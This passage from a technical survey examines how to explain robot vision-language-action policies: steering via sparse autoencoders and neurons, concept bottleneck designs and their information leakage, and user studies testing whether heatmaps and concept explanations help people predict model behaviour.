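6. Compare the action with that of the unedited policy, and with the effect of changing random features.

In symbols, step 2 is

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

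where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Each feature i has a direction vᵢ, which is column i of the decoder's weights. One can steer by adding a fixed amount of it or by rescaling what is already there:

$$h'=h+\alpha v_i\qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i v_i.$$

Rescaling can switch a feature off (α = 0), but it cannot switch on a feature that is absent. In the red-cube example, switching off a feature that represents only redness would stop policies A and C in front of a red cube and leave B's speed at 10 cm/s. If the network learned from red cubes alone, however, the feature may combine redness with being a cube, and switching it off would stop B as well. Swann and colleagues stress on their project page that nothing guarantees that a feature matches a single human concept.

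The reconstruction can also lose information that the policy needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with their reconstructions and let the robot act. In one layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, yet the success rate fell from 68% to zero. They think this happens because OpenVLA outputs its actions as discrete steps, so a small error can select the wrong step and the mistakes build up. π0.5's success rate stayed at or above 95% for every layer they tested.

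π0.5 was not immune, though. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, its success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when the autoencoder worked on an average over the 50 positions that represent the planned movement, even though it captured more than 95% of the variance. Both steering formulas avoid some of this damage because they change the original activation instead of replacing it.

### Neurons for speed and height

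In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) steered individual neurons, so they did not need to train an autoencoder. In a transformer, each neuron of a feed-forward layer adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled by how active the neuron is. Häon and colleagues found the words that each vector makes most likely and grouped neurons with related words, such as "slow" or "up". To steer the model, they set the activation of every neuron in a group to the same value α.

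In simulation, the "fast" groups made OpenVLA's gripper move 27.7% farther on average than the "slow" groups. On a real arm, the "low" group produced the lowest paths and the "slow" group the slowest predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" groups changed the behaviour little. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its normal movement as high and fast. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited actions while the researchers recorded what the steered versions would have done, so the result excludes the effects of feedback.

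All the steered groups of neurons concern movement, though some neurons relate to kinds of object. In the vision-language model from which π0 was built, for example, one neuron's top words were all about computer mice and keyboards. But labeling a neuron by its top words does not show that it responds to those objects in an image or that it affects the robot's choice.

### Features for the phases of a task

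Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA. They inspected 120 features by hand and found that 95 consistently matched a recognisable event or visual state. Most features in the models, however, seemed to represent particular training episodes. In one layer of the π0.5 version trained on LIBERO, their classifier labelled 32 of 2,044 features as general and the rest as memorised. In the version trained on the larger and more varied DROID dataset, it labelled 104 of 2,046 as general. They trained the classifier on only 30 hand-labelled examples and think it missed some general features.

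The general features they describe mark phases of a task, such as lining up above an object, grasping it and carrying it. One feature comes close to representing size. It was strongly active when the robot pinched thin things such as plate edges, and about half as active for cans and blocks. They interpret it as the opening of the grip. Comparing thin and thick objects before the gripper closes could show whether it also responds to the object's thickness. Another feature responded to grasping lids, whether of glass, metal, paper or plastic, which suggests that it represents a kind of object or grasp rather than a material. They found no sign of a separate colour feature in the few cases they examined word by word. The words "black" and "pot" activated the same features in nearly the same way.

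They steered two features, each in three simulated tasks, and both had the effects expected from their labels. The robot hovered above the object without picking it up when the alignment feature was turned up, and it skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination when the carrying feature was turned up. But many other features with clear labels had weak or unpredictable effects, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature can be used to control the robot. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* also credits Swann and colleagues with steering which object a real robot chose when it had no instruction.

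To avoid labelling features manually, Jin and colleagues find the moments when the path of the robot's hand bends or changes, group similar moments into events, and rank features by how sharply their activity changes at those events. Because the events come from the arm's movement, the method is poorly suited to finding object attributes. They acknowledge that it would miss a switch from one object to another if the hand followed the same path.

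Suppressing single event-related features measurably lowered OpenVLA's success rate. In π0.5, changing single features in the vision-language model had little effect, whereas changing almost any selection of highly ranked features in the action expert caused failure. A drop in success shows that a feature matters to the policy, but it is weak evidence that the feature's label is correct. If a feature represents releasing an object, suppressing it should make the robot hold on, not just fail in some way. Jin and colleagues write that their interventions cannot cleanly isolate causal variables.

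### Features that combine an object with its place

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* searched more than 520 autoencoders from five VLA models and found features for 79 concepts involving motion, objects and space. It scored each feature by how much its activity differed between tasks with the concept and tasks without it. But if the bowl tasks also have a different layout from the others, a "bowl" feature may represent the layout instead. As the previous section described, removing the features that matched concepts hardly affected π0.5's success on one set of tasks.

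The researchers argue that steering a single feature cannot show whether a policy responds to an object or to its position in training, because every learned feature mixes the two. They therefore recorded all the activations in two layers of the action expert during one task and inserted them during another. π0.5 followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In tests with a real arm, they moved the object 10–15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm still went to the old position and closed its gripper, whether or not anything was there.

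The researchers conclude that these models replay movements tied to fixed coordinates. The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks from the numbers, because the two layers are the last of 18 in π0.5's action expert, and hardly any computation remains after them that could take the new scene into account. The result shows that the late layers contain an already worked-out movement, but not how the earlier layers chose it. An object's colour or shape would have its effect in that earlier choice.

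Any search for an attribute can confuse it with position, as can happen with concept vectors, so the recordings used for the autoencoder should include each colour in every position.

### Features with several dimensions

A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder has one direction and one value. That suits properties that are either present or absent, but size and position vary continuously, and hues form a circle. Such an autoencoder may divide one of these properties among many features, each covering a narrow range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead gives each feature a block of three values that switch on and off together. The magnitude of the block's activity shows how strongly the feature is present, and the position within the block shows which variant it is.

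The researchers found blocks for markers, containers, fruit and vegetables, parts of the robot, the gripper's opening and the position of the robot's hand. They then steered a VLA model called MolmoAct2 in scenes with two objects, trying to make it reach for the one that the instruction had not named. As a reference, they replaced all the relevant activations with those recorded when the model was aiming for the other object. If Δ_patch is the shift in the predicted movement from this full replacement and Δ_steer the shift from changing a few features, the share recovered is

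$$R=100\,\frac{\langle\Delta_{\mathrm{steer}},\Delta_{\mathrm{patch}}\rangle}{\lVert\Delta_{\mathrm{patch}}\rVert^2}.$$

| What the edit changed | Blocks needed | Recovered | Ordinary features needed | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the noun refers to | 2.2 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Where the objects appear in the image | 20.4 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should go | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

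All these edits moved the arm in the predicted direction. Comparing the number of blocks with the number of ordinary features favours the blocks, because each block contains three values. Changing 20.4 blocks means changing about 61 values, while changing 36 ordinary features recovered a larger share.

Blocks did better than ordinary features when the robot carried out the whole task. The researchers changed only the activations at the noun in the instruction and ran 60 trials with each method. With blocks, the robot went for the other object in every trial and put it in the basket in 93.3% of them. With ordinary features, it went for the other object in 88.3% of trials and put it in the basket in 75.0%.

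This is some of the clearest evidence that steering can control which object a robot takes. But the edit replaced the internal effect of one noun with that of another, much like changing the instruction from "apple" to "banana". The result does not show whether the model finds the banana by its yellow colour, its curved shape or both.

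## Policies that act through named attributes by design

An engineer who can still choose the policy may build one whose actions depend on named attributes, and then read the explanation off the policy itself. The usual design is the concept bottleneck model. One part of the network, g, predicts the attributes from the image x, and a second part, f, computes the output from those predictions alone:

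$$\hat y=f(g(x)).$$

For a robot, ŷ is the action. To train g, someone or something has to label the attributes in the training images.

### Reading and correcting one attribute

Suppose f is linear and sets the speed toward an object to v = 2r̂ + 8ĉ, where r̂ and ĉ are the predictions for "red" and "cube". The camera sees a red ball half hidden behind a bowl, and the network predicts r̂ = 0.9 and ĉ = 0.7. The speed is

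$$v=2(0.9)+8(0.7)=1.8+5.6=7.4\ \text{cm/s}.$$

Colour contributes 1.8 cm/s to the speed, and the mistaken shape contributes 5.6 cm/s. If a person sets ĉ to 0, the speed falls to 1.8 cm/s without retraining. A person can also see from the breakdown that the fault is in shape recognition, not in the rule for acting on the shape.

A linear rule can only add contributions, so it can't represent the invented policy C, which approaches an object only if it is both red and a cube. The closest linear fit over the four objects is v = 5r + 5c − 2.5. A policy using this fit would approach the red cube at 7.5 cm/s instead of 10 cm/s, and a blue cube at 2.5 cm/s instead of not at all.

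A decision tree avoids this problem because it can test for "red" and then for "cube". *ConceptTree* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to choose a real robot's next skill in four long tasks, such as heating bread and brewing coffee. A language model listed the relevant concepts and a vision-language model labelled each training image, so nobody had to label concepts by hand. The method had the best overall completion rates of those compared, including a vision-language model that chose skills directly. In some examples, correcting a single concept corrected the choice of skill. The concepts are mostly states and relations, such as whether a door is open. The tree explains only which skill the robot chose, because a separate low-level policy produces the movement.

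### Naming the objects

Structured Image Representations (SIR), by Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026), turns the image into a scene graph in which each node is a named object, and scores every node for its relevance to the instruction. Only the highest-scoring nodes go on to the part of the network that generates the actions. The table gives success rates on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, with and without three to nine extra objects in the scene.

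| What the policy receives | Standard scenes | Extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 14.8% | 11.5% |
| Graph of all objects | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Selected objects only (SIR) | 19.5% | 19.2% |

Here the readable layer raised the average success rate. It did not help with picking and placing, where SIR succeeded 0.1% of the time and the image policy 1.2%, so the results provide little evidence about how a robot chooses what to pick up. In a second simulator, the image policy completed 1.5 tasks out of five, and a simpler version of the sparse graph completed 1.4.

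In a task that required closing a cabinet or microwave door, SIR almost always kept the robot and gripper nodes in its graphs and dropped both the cabinet and the microwave, yet it still succeeded 65.5% of the time. Mattes and colleagues conclude that the training data contain a positional bias and that the policy makes the same movement wherever the door is. That is plausible, but each node encodes an image crop around its object, and a crop around the robot arm may well include part of the door behind it. Moving the door would show whether its position affects the policy's movement.

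The crops also limit what SIR can explain. A node labelled "cabinet" shows that the policy received information about the cabinet, but the encoding mixes together the cabinet's colour, shape and size. When the nodes contained only readable information (the object's label and box coordinates), the full graph's success rate fell from 17.0% to 11.1%.

The main labelling task is outlining every object, which the simulator did. The supplement to *SIR* reports that when a trained detector supplied the outlines instead, the scores of two versions of the full graph fell from 16.7% and 15.9% to about 12.4%, below the image policy's score. Both versions had trained on perfect outlines, so training on the detector's output might recover some of the loss.

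### Splitting the reward by property

In reinforcement learning, an engineer can name the attributes in the reward. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, trained a simulated arm to pick up cubes and leave bowls, taking the colours in a fixed order from purple down to red. One network predicts the future reward for shape at every point in the image, and another the future reward for colour. If Qₖ(s, a) is the prediction for property k when the arm picks at point a in scene s, the arm chooses

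$$a^*=\arg\max_a\sum_k Q_k(s,a).$$

The table shows their worked example.

| Object | Colour value | Shape value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (chosen) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| Another blue cube | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| Red cube | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

The chosen cube scored 0.54 higher than the red one on colour and 0.229 lower on shape, so colour determined the choice.

However, all three objects are cubes, and their "shape" values range from 0.426 to 0.745. Each value predicts future reward, so it can reflect the chance that the suction cup holds, the reward from later picks, and prediction error. Each network also takes the full colour image as input, so the "shape" network could have relied on colour if colour and shape were correlated in the training data. The split shows which predicted reward led to the arm's action, but not which visible property the network used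 to predict it.

Splitting the reward did not measurably reduce performance. The arm made the best choice 90.9% of the time with the split reward and 87.6% with ordinary training on the summed reward. A flying robot that looked for flat, coloured landing spots scored 90% with both methods. With ten runs per method, such small differences mean little. The method needs no image labels, but someone has to write a reward for each property, and the training system has to be able to measure that property, which is easy in a simulator and harder in the real world.

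### Asking teachers for their reasons

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, collect the reasons for an action along with the demonstration. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and says things like "look at the light on the coffee machine". The training then has two phases:

1. Software blacks out everything except the marked and mentioned objects. An encoder turns the masked image into features, some of which have to equal the markers' positions, and the policy learns to act from these features and the robot's own joint positions.
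2. A second encoder learns to produce the same features from the full image, so that the robot needs no markers or speech when it works alone.

Only the marker positions form a true named layer, because the other features have no names. For example, if the robot should act on whether a light is on, the training ensures only that the light stays visible in the masked image. Masking also does not solve the red-cube problem, because a mask around a red cube preserves both its colour and its shape.

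The second phase can bring back the confusion that the first one removed. If a bowl always stands beside the cup in the training images, the second encoder could use the bowl to locate the cup. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk by adding "play data", images of new arrangements with the relevant objects and positions recorded but no demonstrated actions.

In simulation, CIVIL almost always picked up a block from the middle of the table, where the block never appeared in the demonstrations. The other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The play data for this task included random block positions, so part of CIVIL's advantage may come from those extra position labels.

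The user study measured how much labelling slowed teaching. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. They managed about 11 demonstrations without markers and speech, and about 9 with them. Policies trained on equal amounts of teaching time succeeded about 40% of the time without the reasons and more than 77% with them. Each figure comes from 27 trials, and eight of the ten people had interacted with robots before.

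### A car that acts on named situations

In September 2026, MIT and the self-driving company Motional published a concept-based driving system, CW-Net, in *Nature*. Tomov (2026), one of its developers, describes it in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*. The last stage of the planner acts only on named situations, such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist", and a display shows which ones are active. In benchmarks, its driving capability differed from that of leading driving algorithms by less than 1%.

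During tests, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the researchers ruled this out when they removed it and the car still stopped. A better explanation came from the display, which showed "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" although there was no such vehicle. Tomov attributes this false detection to the planner's training data.

In another test, the car stopped properly for a cyclist, but the display indicated that the planner was not basing its decision on the cyclist. Follow-up analysis found that a separate safety system had applied the brakes. A bottleneck explains only the component it is built into, so in a robot it would not explain actions produced by a separate collision guard or a hand-written grasp routine.

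### Leakage

The main objection to all these designs is that a predicted attribute can carry more than its name says. Suppose a policy has a single concept, "red", and its training rewards it for approaching only red cubes. The network could learn to output r̂ = 0.9 for red cubes, 0.7 for red balls and 0.1 for anything blue, and to set the speed to

$$v=\max\big(0,\;50(\hat r-0.7)\big).$$

The robot approaches red cubes at 10 cm/s and ignores everything else. The decimals of r̂ encode the object's shape, but r̂ labels colours perfectly when rounded to 0 or 1, and the display gives the object's redness as the reason the robot moves. If a person changes the ball's value from 0.7 to 1 because the ball is red, the robot approaches it at 15 cm/s.

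*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this as the information about the right output y that the raw prediction adds to the rounded concept r:

$$I(y;\hat r\mid r)=H(y\mid r)-H(y\mid \hat r,r),$$

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If half the red objects are cubes, knowing that an object is red leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about whether to approach it. The raw prediction removes all of it, so 1 bit leaks.

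Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the task, as here, from leakage about other concepts. The risk is greatest when g and f train together, on the combined loss

$$\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{concept}}+\mathcal L_{\text{task}}.$$

With λ = 0, this is an ordinary network, and training does not push its values to match the concepts they are named after. In one of their experiments, the correct output was "concept 1 or concept 2", the same rule as in the invented policy E. When λ was 0.01, the values for concept 1 resembled the output more than they resembled concept 1.

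They trace leakage to four causes: concept values that can hold too much information, a concept list that omits something the task needs, too little weight on the concept labels, and an f that can't express the right rule. A linear f trained on policy C's behaviour would have this last problem, and joint training could compensate by encoding the missing interaction in the decimals of the concept values. ConceptTree avoids that by using a tree, but its concept layer is also trained to predict the right skill and passes on unrounded values, so it could still leak.

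### Tests and remedies

Several checks need only the trained model or a retrained copy of it:

- **Round the model's own predictions.** *Measuring What Matters* (2026) replaces concept values with the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. This changes no answer about the image, so any change in the output comes from the decimals. The red ball above fails at once, since 0.7 becomes 1 and the robot sets off.
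- **Supply the true concepts.** *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares accuracy with the model's own predictions and with the correct ones. Correct concepts should help. If accuracy drops, the model was relying on something else.
- **Shuffle the labels.** The same paper retrains the model with each image's concept labels swapped for another image's. The labels are now meaningless, so a model that still performs well is getting its information past them. A model that learned its concepts without human labels leaked strongly in these tests.

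Another check is to override a concept and see whether the action changes. In *Prism* (2026), a study of a Go-playing agent, this changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Such a test shows that the concept drives the action, but not that its name is right, so the leaky "red" value would pass easily. For the car, one could check whether "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" also activates when the car brakes for other reasons, which would suggest that it had become a general signal to brake.

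The simplest remedy is to train g and f separately on the true labels and pass on only rounded values. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on data whose concepts carried no information about the answer. Unrounded concepts still gave high accuracy, but rounding reduced it to about 50%, which is chance. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) warns that forcing all information through the named concepts can greatly reduce performance. This would be a problem for distance in a robot policy, because "near" or "far" is too coarse to guide a gripper. Adding the missing attributes to the list is better where possible, but each one needs labels.

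Rounding also doesn't fix a detector that learned the wrong property. As with probes and concept vectors, a "cube" detector may actually detect red if the cubes in its training images were all red and nothing else was. Its label would then be false even though no information leaks in the technical sense. Testing the detector on a recoloured cube would reveal the error.

### Why a bottleneck cannot explain an existing policy

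Suppose a robot already runs policy A, which approaches anything red. To explain it, an engineer trains a bottleneck policy on the same red-cube demonstrations and finds that shape contributes 10 cm/s and colour contributes nothing. This correctly describes the new policy, which happens to be policy B, but not the policy the robot runs. Training the new policy to copy A's actions doesn't help if the engineer uses only red cubes, because A and B act alike on those. Adding red balls and blue cubes would force the copy to follow colour, but the engineer would first have to run A on those objects, which would already show that A follows colour.

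CW-Net's concepts are guaranteed to be behind the car's decisions only while the version with the bottleneck is driving, even though the name suggests a wrapper around an existing planner. Zewe (2026), in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, writes that CW-Net explains the car's decisions without altering its driving performance. But two versions with similar average performance can still make different decisions in particular scenes, and for different reasons.

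## How the methods compare when the true cause is known and when people use them

Nobody knows in advance why an ordinary robot policy acts as it does, so explanations of its actions can't be checked against a known cause. Researchers can create a known cause by training a model that has to depend on an attribute they choose. A good explanation method should identify that attribute. It should also leave out attributes the model ignores, because a method that flags every attribute will always include the right one. The tests that have scored heatmaps and concept methods this way used image classifiers, not robot policies.

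### Making a model depend on one thing

Planting a correlation doesn't establish the true cause, because if every training target is a red cube, the trainer still can't tell whether the result is policy A, B or C. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making everything except the planted feature useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two bird species, kept each label with probability r and flipped it otherwise. They then altered part of every image that had a positive label, by shifting the hue, changing the brightness, blurring, or adding noise or a watermark. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). When r = 0.5, that limit is 50%, so a classifier that scores 95% must be using the alteration.

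If sᵢ is the heatmap's score for pixel i and R is the region that the alteration can affect, the share of credit in the right place is

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|},$$

which should be close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 classifiers, and 70% of them passed 95% accuracy. None of the five methods they tried on these (gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with 69% of its credit in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would have put 40%. For most combinations of method and alteration, the share hardly rose during training, although the classifiers were relying more and more on the alteration.

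Even a perfect score would show only that the map found the right place, not whether the hue or the brightness had changed there.

### False alarms

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) also tested whether explanations leave out a signal that the classifier ignores. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. To check whether a classifier relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes. They counted the classifier as relying on the signal if its prediction switched to the class with the planted signal for more than 85% of these images, and as ignoring it if fewer than 10% switched.

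The table shows how closely each heatmap of an image with a tag resembled a map that marks only the tag. Scores above 0.75 mean high similarity, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Heatmap | Hand X-rays: relies on tag | Hand X-rays: ignores tag | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
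| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps were almost the same whether or not the classifier used the tag, so a viewer could learn almost nothing from seeing the tag highlighted. Guided backpropagation, which had also failed the weight-randomisation test, highlighted the tag most strongly in both cases. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

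TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it missed the blur. When they left the tag out of the tested concepts, the defective classifier's scores looked like those of a sound one. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms, but this may overstate its reliability, because the sound classifiers had probably never seen the tag paired with a class. In the coloured-bar experiment of Goyal and colleagues, where the classifier had seen such a pairing, TCAV did raise a false alarm.

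Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about spurious signals, participants gave a defective classifier a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanations and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds tested. The median fell to 2 among those who were warned and saw TCAV scores, the only group to reject the classifier. But this group's median rating for the sound classifier was also low, at 3.

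*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods on unknown signals and concludes, more optimistically, that some of the methods may work.

### Planted colour and shape

These tests mostly planted signals in their own region of the image. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the robot problem by planting colour and shape in the same object. The researchers generated pictures of two types of abstract animal, built from blocks, that differ in the position of their legs. The animals' colour ranged from red to blue and the blocks' shape from cube to sphere, and the researchers correlated both with the type of animal. They then changed one attribute at a time to measure what the trained classifier used.

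Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the classifier's output. A second saw counterfactuals, in which a network redraws a picture to raise or lower the classifier's score. The third saw concepts that an algorithm had discovered, displayed as highlighted regions. Of 240 participants, 192 gave usable answers, and the last three columns show how many of them were right.

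| Attribute | Answers flipped by changing it | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |

Guessing would have given 50%, so the concepts misled people more than they helped. Participants complained that the highlight covered the whole animal, so the cause could have been its colour, shape or rotation. Counterfactuals made the colour bias easier to find, but overall they were not significantly better than the sorted pictures. They were worse for judging the background because the redrawn pictures also changed it slightly, and some people mistook this side effect for a cause.

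In the second column, changing the block shape flipped almost as few answers as changing the posture, yet only shape counted as relevant. Changing the shape moved the classifier's score in a consistent direction (R² = 0.31), while changing the posture moved it at random (R² near 0). An attribute test should therefore average the signed changes, because averaging their sizes would make noise look like an effect.

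### How far robot policies have had the same test

Greydanus and colleagues tested heatmaps on Atari agents with a known cue, hint pixels added to the screen. The heatmaps identified the cue, but it occupied a separate part of the screen.

The nearest equivalent on a real robot is a bookshelf task in *CUPID* (2025). The robot had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each appeared mostly with one background colour. In tests with the white background, which usually appeared with horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. *CUPID* estimates how much each demonstration contributes to success or failure. It singled out the horizontal pulls with a white background, and rebalancing the data raised success to 84%.

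This is good evidence that the method found harmful demonstrations, but weaker evidence about colour, because the background stayed white throughout the tests and rebalancing may also have changed how often the policy saw each movement. A person still has to notice what the selected demonstrations have in common.

More often, researchers present a heatmap of a robot's mistake without knowing the cause. In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a two-armed robot told to pack a stuffed yak packed a bag of chips instead in 11 of 20 trials. The policy's attention map for the word "yak" was diffuse, while a better policy's map centred on the toy. The researchers describe the first policy as relying on spurious aspects of the scene. The map fits that description but does not show which aspects, which could be the bag's colour, size or position.

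Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on models with known causes before analysing the real model, and an engineer could do this for a robot. To make colour the cause, the engineer would record demonstrations in which the target is always red, its shape and position vary at random, and every scene contains an object of the same shape in another, equally bright colour. If the policy trained on these demonstrations finds its targets, and recolouring the targets redirects the policy, colour is the cause. An explanation method passes if it identifies colour as the cause and gives shape a score near zero, and does the reverse on a second policy for which colour and shape have swapped roles.

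### Feeling helped and predicting correctly

People can feel that an explanation has helped them without predicting the model any better. The VisionMask survey, for example, measured only the feeling.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured prediction. They collected data from 1,150 people and analysed about 240 for each of three image classifiers. Participants studied 15 pictures with the classifier's answers, in three sessions. Some also saw heatmaps, others saw none, and a control group saw maps unrelated to the classifier. After each session they predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures, this time without heatmaps. The usefulness of a method is

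$$\text{Utility}=\frac{\text{accuracy after training with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}},$$

combined over the sessions. A value above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Hiding patches | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
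| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow, and Grad-CAM raised people's accuracy in the last session from 62.9% to 84.1%. No method helped with the foxes. A standard faithfulness score, which measures how far the classifier's output drops when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted, did not predict which heatmaps would be useful, and the more faithful heatmaps were, if anything, slightly less useful.

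Heatmaps were more useful when the highlighted regions looked more different between the two classes. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where to look but not what matters there, such as whether an ear is pointed or round. If they are right, heatmaps should help people predict the actions of a robot that relies on the wall behind the table, but not one that confuses a cube's colour with its shape.

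In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine-learning experience to judge which of two classifiers would be right about an image, and to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's answer. They tested real heatmaps and an "oracle", an artificial map drawn to give the answer away. Accuracy on the first task was 67.8% without explanations and 75.6% with the oracle always visible. On the second, it was 56.9% without explanations and 68.1% with the oracle. Neither gain was statistically significant, but each figure has a margin of error of about 9 to 12 points, so the study can't rule out a real benefit.

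The oracle did help people describe the classifiers in the first task. Of those who saw it, 41.7% mentioned that one classifier misclassified cars as buses or trains, compared with 16.7% of those without explanations. In the second task, explanations seem to have distracted people. Of those without explanations, 83.3% noticed that blurring never changed a negative answer, compared with 12.5% of those who saw real heatmaps and 33.3% of those who saw the oracle.

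Two studies involved robots. In *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (Qian and Unhelkar, 2024), a robot sorted blocks by colour and size, taking tall red ones first, then tall green, small red and small green. The explanations were examples of the robot's behaviour, which all 24 participants could request in a simulator. One group could also set up scenes for the real robot. In familiar situations, the two groups predicted the robot's actions with 97% and 100% accuracy. In unfamiliar situations, such as those with strange objects or different lighting, accuracy was 75% without the real robot and 81% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.20). Yet participants rated the real robot's importance for their learning at 6.2 out of 7.

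Every group received examples, so the study doesn't show how much the examples helped. The robot recognised blocks by hand-written rules and computed its policy from a stated reward, so it was much simpler than a learned visual controller. One participant tested the colour attribute unprompted by offering the robot a green pack of gum and green markers to see whether it would take anything green.

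De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, put 24 people in virtual reality with a robot that steered by laser distance readings, not a camera. Objects glowed according to the gradient of the robot's speed. Participants ranked five objects by their importance to the robot, and the glow raised their agreement with the correct ranking from 0.42 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This means they put roughly 76% of object pairs in the right order instead of 71%. However, the "correct" ranking came from the same gradients as the glow, so the result shows that people could read the display but doesn't test whether the display was right about the robot.

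Participants' ratings of how well they could perceive, understand and predict the robot rose from 4.6 to about 5.5 out of 7. The ratings rose just as much when participants saw only the laser beams, even though the beams did not significantly improve their rankings. Neither display significantly affected trust, and participants did not have to predict where the robot would go next.

The best explanation also depends on the user's task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) used lists of feature weights instead of images. Faithful explanations helped people spot a forbidden feature and predict the output, while robust ones, which change little between similar inputs, helped with what-if questions. Faithfulness can therefore matter to users, even though the deletion score did not predict how useful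 heatmaps were.

### What each method needs and what it can establish

| Method | Access | What the user supplies | Cost | What the output names | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient heatmap, Grad-CAM | Gradients | Action target | One backward pass | Pixels or regions | A tiny change here would alter the action |
| Attention map | Activations | Choice of layers | Almost none | Image patches | The network gave this patch a large weight |
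| Masking heatmap | Outputs | Action target, replacement pixels | About 100 policy runs per image | Regions | The action depends on this region, given that replacement |
| Local surrogate | Outputs | Switches, a baseline | About 1,000 policy runs per image | Whatever the switches control | Near this input, this switch changes the action by this much |
| Attribute changes | Outputs | List of attributes, matched scenes | Often 50 or more rollouts per condition | Attributes | Changing this attribute changes the action in scenes like these |
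| Concept vector | Activations, gradients | Example and comparison pictures | Dozens of pictures per concept, repeated fits | A named concept | A small step in this direction would raise the action target |
| Probe | Activations | Labels | One small classifier per layer | A labelled attribute | This layer encodes the attribute |
| Sparse autoencoder with steering | Activations, and the ability to edit them | Names for the features | Training on many recorded runs, then new rollouts | Learned features | Changing this feature changes the action |
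| Policy with named attributes | Retraining | List of concepts, labels | A full training run | Named concepts | These values determined the new policy's action |

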